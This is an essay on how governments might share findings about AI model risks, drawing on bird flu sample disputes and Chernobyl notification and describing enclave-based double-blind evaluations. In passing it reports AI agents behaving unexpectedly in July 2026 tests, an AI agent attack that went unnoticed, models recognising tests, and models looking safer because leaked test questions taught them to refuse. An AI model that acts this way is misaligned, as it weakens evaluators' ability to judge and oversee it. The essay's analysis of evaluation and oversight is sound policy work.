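### Indonesia's refusal

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed many of those it infected. By early 2007 it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and scientists feared that a few mutations would let it spread easily from person to person.

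*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia gave to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesian scientists also complained, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*, that from April 2006 foreign researchers presented results on Indonesian viruses at conferences without notifying Indonesia, and offered co-authorship only when their papers were nearly finished.

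The larger grievance was about who would get the vaccine. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) puts normal production at 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of it for rich countries. In a pandemic, Indonesia could have supplied the virus and then been unable to get the vaccine made from it. On 7 February 2007, Indonesia announced both its refusal and a deal with the American drug company Baxter, which would develop a vaccine from the strains and help Indonesia manufacture it (TIME, *A New Flu Fight*).

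In *Haggling over viruses*, Elbe (2010) argues that treating bird flu as a security threat contributed to the dispute. Frightened governments rushed to stockpile vaccines and drugs that were already scarce, which gave countries a reason to demand a guaranteed share.

Indonesia had a plausible legal case. No treaty had governed the flu network, which had operated by custom for decades. New international health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, oblige states to give WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. The United States maintained that this included virus samples. Fidler also sets out the opposing reading, that "information" means facts and knowledge and so does not cover the samples themselves.

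### What other countries could not do meanwhile

Most human H5N1 cases since January 2006 had occurred in Indonesia, along with most clusters in which the virus had probably passed between people. Without samples from those patients, foreign laboratories could not check whether the virus was mutating to spread more easily or resist drugs. They also could not update diagnostic tests for the Indonesian strains or make sure a vaccine would work against them.

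By January 2008 the network had chosen 13 H5N1 viruses as the basis for vaccines. According to WHO (2008), four came from Hong Kong, three from Vietnam and only one from Indonesia. The single Indonesian virus is only weak evidence of the effect of Indonesia's refusal, because the choice also depends on how much the viruses differ.

No pandemic came out of Indonesia, so no deaths can be traced to its refusal to share influenza samples. But the refusal left other countries unable to tell whether a pandemic was starting, much as AISI could not tell in September 2026 whether Claude Mythos 5.1 was a large improvement over its predecessor.

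The dispute was hard to settle. In March 2007 UPI's *Indonesia will share bird flu virus* reported a deal under which WHO would use the samples only to assess risk and not pass them to companies, but the deal didn't last. In August a WHO official said that Indonesia was endangering the whole world, and in September Indonesia sent some samples. *Indonesia sees progress on bird flu sharing* (Rondonuwu and Davies, 2008) reported that in December 2008 the country's health minister was still waiting for the details of a new system before ending the boycott.

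### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The Framework is not binding, but it works through two standard contracts that are. One covers laboratories within the flu network, and the other requires outsiders who want the viruses, such as vaccine makers, to give something in return.

Under the model text in WHO's *SMTA 2*, a vaccine maker must accept at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, so that poorer countries don't have to wait for rich ones to finish buying. Manufacturers that use the network also contribute money each year. WHO records transfers of the viruses in a public online system, which should make it harder for someone to use a sample in a patent without others knowing.

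*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that 17 vaccine makers, which account for 87 per cent of expected production, have signed. They have promised about 11 per cent of the world's pandemic flu vaccine, or up to 940 million doses in the first year. Manufacturers have also paid more than $350 million, which has supported preparations in 86 countries.

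These results come from WHO staff who work on the programme, and they measure what the suppliers of samples were promised. They don't show how many more viruses countries have sent, or how much sooner they sent them. There has also been no flu pandemic since 2011, so the promises have not been tested in one. Rawlings and colleagues concede that a government could ban vaccine exports, as several did during COVID-19, and that the contracts would not override the ban.

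Technology has opened another gap, because a laboratory can now do much of its work from a virus's genetic sequence, which can be sent by email. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the Framework doesn't count sequence data as shared biological material, so the same contracts don't apply to it.

### After the American exit

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025. A few weeks later, a WHO official said CDC had stopped reporting to two of WHO's flu databases, according to WebJosh's *U.S. hasn't sent essential seasonal flu data to WHO*. American agencies still took part in that month's meeting on vaccine strains. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and a month later CDC scientists again joined the meeting, this time only by video.

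The exchange of influenza samples has mostly survived. WHO pays to ship the samples, and NPR (2026) reports that shipments slowed when US funding stopped, though WHO says it has resumed them. In April, WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) still listed the United States among the hosts of the seven main laboratories. Three more laboratories, in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong, were joining.

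The experts' recommendations in February and September both included the same two viruses from Missouri and Pennsylvania. The viruses' names date them to 2025, before the exit took effect, so they show little about what the United States has shared since.

The United States is probably continuing out of self-interest. Daniel Jernigan, a former CDC official, told CIDRAP that CDC receives viruses from around the world and provides specialised testing to the other laboratories. A government still needs to know which flu is coming after it leaves WHO. Jernigan expects the United States to lose influence, since scientists who attend only by video have less say in the choice of strains.

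Extending the bargain to other diseases has gone badly. States adopted a general Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the exchange of samples and benefits for later talks. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes how the draft grew from seven pages to thirty-seven as every proposal reappeared. In October the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source, reported in *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) that the dispute over samples and drug patents was still holding up the agreement.

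### Chernobyl, hour by hour

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 800 miles away, put a foot in a radiation detector for a routine check and got a high reading. The times below come from several accounts, including a chronology from the anti-nuclear group WISE. Chernobyl was two hours ahead of Sweden.

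| Event | Chernobyl time | Hours since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Saturday, 01:24 | 0 |
| Alarm at Forsmark | Monday, 09:00 | 56 |
| Reports reach Sweden's radiation institute | Monday, about 12:00 | 59 |
| Announcement on Soviet television | Monday, 21:00 | 68 |

Forsmark's managers thought their own plant was leaking. They sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Then high readings came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland, and weather data showed the wind had carried the material from the east. Sweden could analyse the fallout quickly because its defence research institute already ran a network of air-sampling stations, as IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety* explains.

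When the Scandinavians asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, TIME reported at the time. They then admitted in a four-sentence television statement that an accident had damaged a reactor, but did not say when the explosion happened or how much radiation had been released.

Sweden lost two days of preparation because of the delay. Its radiation institute assembled a task force within half an hour of the first reports, organised measurements across the country and restricted grazing, because cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk. With a warning on Saturday, it could have done much of this before the cloud arrived, and the Forsmark plant, which had no fault, would not have been evacuated. But the delay probably did limited harm to Swedes' health. According to the Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne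 gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, radiation in Uppsala rose significantly with the rain on the night of 29 April, when the authorities were already at work.

People near the reactor suffered far more from the secrecy. The authorities did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant, until Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. Thousands of people who were children in the region at the time later developed thyroid cancer, largely from contaminated milk. Prompt warnings and iodine tablets would have prevented some of these cases, though nobody can say how many.

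### What states must now report

On 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then promptly supply what it knows about:

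- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the cause and the likely course of events
- the amount and composition of the release, and the height it reached
- the weather, and any measurements of radiation in the surroundings
- the protective measures it has taken or planned outside the site

A neighbour needs this information to protect its people, and little of it would help anyone copy a reactor. But the Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and it leaves the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. It would not have directly helped the people of Pripyat, and it doesn't cover accidents that endanger only a state's own population.

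### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who work on AI incidents already cite these precedents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the Convention and the health regulations, as well as rules on air accidents and on computer failures in finance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites nuclear reporting rules and a study of Chernobyl's consequences. The comparison is useful, but AI differs from both cases in ways that mostly make sharing harder.

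| | Bird flu samples | Chernobyl | Closed AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect the danger themselves? | only once the virus spreads abroad | yes, within about two days | seldom, and usually after an attack |
| Is the information commercially valuable? | yes, for vaccines | hardly | yes |
| Is it dangerous in itself? | yes, if it is a live virus | no | some of it, such as jailbreak transcripts |
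| Who holds it? | a state | a state | usually a company |

The most serious objection to the Chernobyl analogy is that no instrument in Stockholm can detect a dangerous ability in a model running on a server in California. The Soviet government, by contrast, admitted the accident after foreigners had measured the radiation, and a state that signs the Convention knows its neighbours have instruments too. Even when an AI agent attacks somebody, the victim may see only an ordinary break-in. Anthropic had full records of its own tests and still overlooked one such attack for seven months.

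Bird flu is the closer parallel to AI, because outsiders can eventually get what they were refused, but only once the danger has reached them. The same happened with Zika in 2016, when Brazilian law held up access to samples of the virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* notes that negotiations over access became redundant when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect their own samples. Open-weight models similarly let a foreign institute study an ability, but by then criminals have it too.

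Commercial value helps to explain why the Convention took five months and the flu agreement more than four years. Telling a neighbouring country about an accident is embarrassing but costs little, whereas sharing vaccines costs money. The flu agreement was possible because each side had something the other lacked. Poorer countries had the viruses, and companies in richer countries had the factories. In AI the same few companies hold both the evidence and the product, which is why the European Union spent five months waiting for one of them to give its cybersecurity agency access. A country without a leading developer has less to offer, but it could trade reports of AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals and banks for early notice of the software flaws that new models find.

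The deal that failed in March 2007 would have let WHO use flu samples to assess risk but kept them from companies. It didn't satisfy Indonesia, which wanted vaccines. A similar deal may work better for AI. An AI developer's main commercial worry about testers is distillation, which means training another model on its model's answers. A rule that allows testing but prohibits such training would address this worry, if the developer trusts the tester to obey it.

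Governments can share dangerous material, as the flu network has long done with live viruses. A few high-security laboratories handle the originals, and scientists then engineer safer versions for vaccine production. By January 2008, 292 institutions had received at least one of these safer versions. The Canadian AI institute's idea of giving trusted bodies more detail than the public would work in much the same way. But a transcript is easier to leak than a virus, since anyone who has it can copy it in a second, and that is a good reason to keep the number of trusted bodies small.

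Nuclear regulators have already dealt with the obstacle of private ownership. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, but private companies run many reactors elsewhere, and a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. So national law requires operators to report to the government first. American plants must tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. AI has only the beginnings of such a system, with a European reporting duty and an American one announced in October 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This rule is sensible because fear of blame gives people in any field a reason to stay silent, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) expects it to encourage rapid sharing.

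A last difficulty is deciding what to report. An explosion has a time and a place, but a model's ability to hack may emerge gradually, and testers may disagree about whether it is there at all. The health regulations deal with a similar problem by asking a state four questions about an event:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
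4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. If "public safety" replaced "public health" in the questions, AISI's accident of July 2026 would probably have qualified, although AISI found no real-world harm. The agents' conduct was unexpected, and testers in other countries could have seen the same behaviour in the same models. The scheme's weakness is that each state answers the questions about itself, and a government worried about its exports has a reason to answer no.

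## Proposals for sharing findings without giving away secrets

A report on an AI model usually mixes harmless facts with sensitive ones, so a government that can't share all of it can often share some. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to sort the contents. It focuses on what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network, because those two hold most of the information the other members lack.

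### Three levels of trust

An institute first considers whether sharing would do any good, for instance by helping governments agree on standards, building trust or letting other institutes do more of the work. If so, it answers two questions:

1. Is the information sensitive, or does it belong to a company?
2. If it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable AI or endanger national security?

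If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the information is a "no brainer", and the institute shares it with the whole Network. If the answer to either is clearly yes, the information is "high trust", and the institute keeps it from the Network but might give it to one trusted ally. Anything else falls in the "gray area", where the institute decides case by case.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
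| No brainer | standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Gray area | test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do |
| High trust | test results and model access before release, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, weights and training secrets |

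A test result moves from "high trust" to the gray area on the day the developer releases the model. This rule works for an ordinary product but poorly for a restricted one such as Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic would probably have objected to wider sharing as much after the release as before it.

Thurnherr also weighs only the interests of the institutes that share. If Kenya misses a warning, Thurnherr counts the loss only to the extent that it damages Kenya's trust in London and Washington. The sorting would change if the institutes gained legal power to demand information, because they would depend less on companies' goodwill.

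### One report in three versions

Suppose an institute has tested a closed model that is now on sale, to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The following results are invented. Forty novices planned a piece of laboratory work, a harmless stand-in for the real thing, with the model's help. Forty others had only a search engine. Eighteen people in the first group succeeded and eight in the second, or 45 against 20 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error on this difference is

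1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.20,

so the model raises the success rate by somewhere between 5 and 45 percentage points. The institute also questioned the model about dangerous pathogens with its safeguards off, and found several jailbreaks that worked with the safeguards on.

Applying Thurnherr's two questions to each part of the report could give this split:

| Part of the report | Public | All Network members | One close ally |
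|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, margin of error, whether safeguards were on | yes | yes | yes |
| Design of the novice trial, grading rules, effort spent on elicitation | in outline | yes | yes |
| How often each broad type of jailbreak worked | no | yes | yes |
| Which stage of weapons work the model helps with most | no | no | yes |
| Questions about pathogens, with the model's answers | no | no | yes, for cleared staff |
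| The jailbreak prompts themselves | no | no | yes, after the developer has them |
| What the developer filtered out of the training data | no | no | if the developer agrees |

The public version of a finding can still change how people assess a risk. METR (2026) describes a real laboratory trial with novices, in which AI models from mid-2025 seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk after reading the result, which gave no instructions that someone could misuse.

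With the Network's version, an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa could repeat the trial on the commercial model without either side having to name a pathogen to the other. If the institute got similar results from another 80 people, the combined margin of error would shrink from 20 points to 14 (20/√2).

The ally's version lets the ally check the judgment itself, including whether the testers asked the right questions. AISI points out that state-backed evaluators can bring national security expertise to such tests. The questions may therefore be secret, and could then be shared only with countries that have an established channel for secrets, such as the Five Eyes. The ally would also learn where the model helps most. Thurnherr warns that if results of this kind leaked, they could point malicious people towards approaches they would not otherwise have thought promising.

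### What rivals could study together

The Network's members are mostly on good terms. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider the harder case of countries like the United States and China. They judge each research topic by four dangers. Joint work could:

- advance the abilities of AI in general, including harmful ones
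- help the rival more than oneself
- reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks
- give the rival an opening to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They conclude that two topics may be particularly suitable. One is verification, meaning methods for checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The two sides can limit verification to facts they have agreed to reveal, whereas an evaluation may uncover something new about a model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a rival builds a backdoor into the checking tool and uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

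The other suitable topic is protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. These mostly consist of what both sides already know. Countries sometimes try to shape international standards to favour their own companies, but that is a familiar problem in many industries.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. A computing centre built for safety research could also train harmful models. A joint test of dangerous abilities may reveal elicitation techniques that a rival can use to improve its products. For example, testers once found that models did much better when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. The researchers don't rule out all joint evaluations, since testing whether a model spreads falsehoods gives away little.

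In autumn 2026 the United States and China chose a channel for incidents and an exchange of testing practices, which are close to the topics the study favours. But each government most wants to know whether the other's models can hack or help make weapons, which is among the riskier topics to share.

Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits for later research. Cooperation on a risky topic may still be worthwhile. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The topic was extremely sensitive, but an accident on either side would have endangered both.

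### Four reasons to keep a finding secret

The best reason to keep findings about biology and hacking secret is that they could help someone cause harm, which is known as an information hazard. Splitting the report removes much of this danger. So does delaying publication, because a jailbreak is of little use once the developer has blocked it. But delay helps only with closed models, because the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

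Companies also want to protect trade secrets, though a score reveals little about how a developer built the model. For more sensitive material, the institute and the developer can agree on what the institute may share and with whom before the test, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Beers and Toner (2025) argue in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that outsiders can now test a model without seeing its secrets, and that companies can therefore no longer treat secrecy as a conclusive reason to refuse outside testing.

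Test questions can also leak into training data. A model that has trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. In a safety test, the model may look safer than it is because it has learned to refuse those exact questions while still answering similar ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. If ten institutes share one set of questions, and each sends it to several developers' servers, the questions won't stay secret for long.

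Institutes could instead share the type of task, the difficulty and the grading rules, and each write their own questions. This would also help avoid what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same approach and shares its mistakes. To compare scores, institutes would still need some common questions and a safe way to use them.

Finally, a government may reasonably fear that others will use a shared finding against its companies. The EU's AI Office took part in the Network's third joint test, and it can also fine developers. If AISI told the Network that an American model's safeguards were broken, the AI Office would have a reason to open a case. Governments can also use findings as advertising, as the US commerce secretary did with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

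Governments could promise to use shared findings only to judge risk, and to give the developer time to respond before anyone publishes. That promise would be hard to keep, because an official who knows that a product is dangerous can't easily leave it on the market. A better argument for sharing findings is that secrecy protects the developer only until a customer, a journalist or a criminal finds the same flaw.

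### How to test a model without seeing it

The developer wants to keep the weights secret and the tester wants to keep the questions secret, but someone has to run the model on the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of closed models needs to protect both.

A secure enclave can provide it. This is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An enclave can also prove which software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The enclave computes and signs a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.

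The idea was proposed before suitable hardware existed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that enclaves were available only on ordinary chips, not on the specialised ones that run large AI models. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip with an enclave. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed using enclaves to keep both the model and the benchmark private.

Trask and colleagues' version uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. It works as follows.

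1. The developer and the tester agree on a test. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock version of its material to practise on.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and compare it with the one they expect. If the two differ, they send nothing.
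4. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, through encrypted connections. They also send the programs that run the model and process its answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's program and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The review is the difficult step. The developer could write a program that copies the questions out of the enclave, and the tester could write one that copies the weights. But the programs may also contain trade secrets, so neither side wants to show all of its code. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its program. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out.

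### From five questions to Gemini

Two pilots have tried this between organisations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the one from 2024. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum, announced the other on 27 August 2026.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model |
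| Questions | five rows of a public biology dataset | unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and a private set from Singapore's institute |
| Tester | AISI staff | AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, then Singapore's institute |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | one NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
| Time | 28 minutes 3 seconds | not reported |
| Real secrets at stake | none | the weights and the questions |

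In the 2024 pilot, which was a rehearsal, moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, or 4 per cent of the total time. The participants spent the rest on a joint call, preparing and approving the computation. NVIDIA says encryption slows the chip by less than 5 per cent. The main constraint is therefore people's time, and in 2026 Trask and colleagues again named legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck.

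The second pilot protected real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the testers could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. The MLCommons prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The technical report does not give the scores, the number of prompts or the financial cost, so the pilot shows that the procedure works, but a government can learn nothing about Gemini from it.

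The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because parts of the software that runs Gemini are proprietary and removing them would have taken too much engineering. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must rely on the cloud provider to guard the hardware against physical attack. A foreign government with secret questions would probably prefer a cloud that the developer doesn't own, as in the 2024 pilot.

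China would have a harder time finding a neutral host. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, whose chips made these pilots possible, are all American, so a Chinese institute would have to trust that no American agency could obtain the manufacturers' keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a separate security component outside the AI chip could replace the enclave. Rivals might find it easier to inspect or build such a component together.

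The pilots were also small. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 chips for the weights alone. Those chips must exchange data, and the timing of that traffic can reveal something about the model even if nobody can read the data. Google and its partners say their next step is clusters of many machines. NIST is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

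A larger version could have eased one of the disputes of 2026. The EU hesitated over how much of its systems Anthropic would see if ENISA used Mythos on European software, and an enclave would have hidden that software from the company. It would have helped AISI less in September, because Washington's demand to test first had little to do with the risk of British testers copying the weights.

### What a certified score leaves out

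An enclave can certify that a particular program ran a particular model and produced a particular score, but not that the tester tried hard enough. As in any other test, a low score could still be the result of weak testing.

Sealing the test can even make elicitation harder. A good tester reads the answers, changes the prompts, adds tools and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. Testers can still change the prompts if both sides have approved a program that accepts any prompt, and AVERI's staff could read Gemini's answers. But adding a tool or doing extra training requires new code. If preparing and approving each change took as long as it did in the 2024 pilot, fifty changes would take more than 22 hours of joint work (50 × 26.9 minutes).

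Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that testers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers to questions. In principle, an enclave could run this examination and release only the findings. But the tester has to know something about the model's structure to write the program that examines it, and in the 2024 pilot that structure was visible only because GPT-2 is public.

Testing AI agents in an enclave is also difficult, because an agent may need to download tools and an enclave is supposed to let nothing out. That isolation would have been useful during the accidents of July 2026, but it means the tester has to bring the whole simulated network inside.

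A certificate also doesn't show that the tested model is the one customers use. Beers and Toner expect future versions to catch a developer who swaps an audited model for an unaudited one. The developer can still refuse, since the model's owner could approve or reject every question in OpenMined's deployments so far. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that require companies to accept important research. The AI Act gives the EU part of this power, but AISI has nothing comparable.

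### Mathematical proof of a score

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, c = H(W, r), where W stands for the weights, r for a random number and H for a hash function. The commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. After the test, the developer publishes a score s with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement here is:

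There are weights W and a number r such that H(W, r) = c, and the model with weights W scores s on the questions Q.

A developer that secretly tested a safer model could not produce a valid proof, because that model's weights would not match c. A ministry in Nairobi could check the proof on its own computer without trusting the developer, the cloud provider or the American government.

But whoever constructs the proof has to run the model on the questions. If the developer does this, it sees the questions and the tester can't safely use them again, unless the two sides combine the proof with an enclave or another way of computing on hidden data. Constructing the proof also takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to account for every arithmetic step, so the method is poorly suited to a hacking test in which an agent works for hours. Bucknall and colleagues include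 audits with verifiable results among the topics that rivals could develop together. Such audits are a good candidate because the mathematics is public and each side can check it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to let outsiders into the company and trust them to keep its secrets. This suits elicitation much better than a sealed test does, because the outsiders can try many methods, read internal records and question the staff.

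OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

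METR had already shown that an evaluator can criticise the company that gave it confidential access. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material about its claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

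Redactions are less of a problem for readers in other countries if an independent evaluator has seen the removed passages and says whether they were important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

This may be the most useful arrangement so far for a government with no access of its own, because that government gets the published findings at the same time as the US government does. But it can't choose the questions, and METR won't test, for example, whether a model could break into the Portuguese tax office. Private evaluators may also lack the secret knowledge that a weapons test requires, and a company that invited them can decline to invite them again. An embedded evaluator could partly make up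 for these limits by running a foreign institute's secret questions for it, if the company allowed that.

### Reports from public evidence

Governments can also pool information that is already public, as in the *International AI Safety Report*, which began with an interim edition in May 2024. Britain led the work, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the EU and the UN. Bucknall and colleagues cite the report as evidence that very different states can agree on a shared account of the science, but also see a risk that politics distorts such efforts.

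These reports give away no secrets and are open to countries without a testing institute. They also make scattered findings easier to use. An official who reads that models increasingly recognise tests will trust the next reassuring score less. But the reports can't include what nobody has published, and they take months to produce, while new models arrive every few weeks. In April 2026 a report based on public evidence could have explained why hacking ability mattered, but it could not have tested Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

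The UN has since set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, after its advisers recommended an independent scientific panel that would report yearly on AI's abilities and risks. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres describes the panel as giving all countries "the same evidence to work from". A companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets every country take part in the discussion.

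### A global framework within a year

In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quoted a warning that isolated, "unverifiable" voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

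Two of Guterres's requests directly concern information about models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

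Participants in Barbados also proposed that poorer countries share regional pools of AI chips. Such pools would also help with testing, because a government can download an open-weight model for free but needs expensive hardware to run it.

A year is short but not unrealistic, since governments agreed on nuclear accident notification within five months of Chernobyl. Incident reports are probably the best place to start, because sharing them requires no access to anyone's models and the near misses of July 2026 showed how useful such reports are. A common testing regime would take longer, because governments would have to agree on who may test a closed model. Neither the United States nor China has offered such access to the other, let alone to the UN. In Shenzhen, only days before Guterres spoke, President Trump also rejected global rules for AI.
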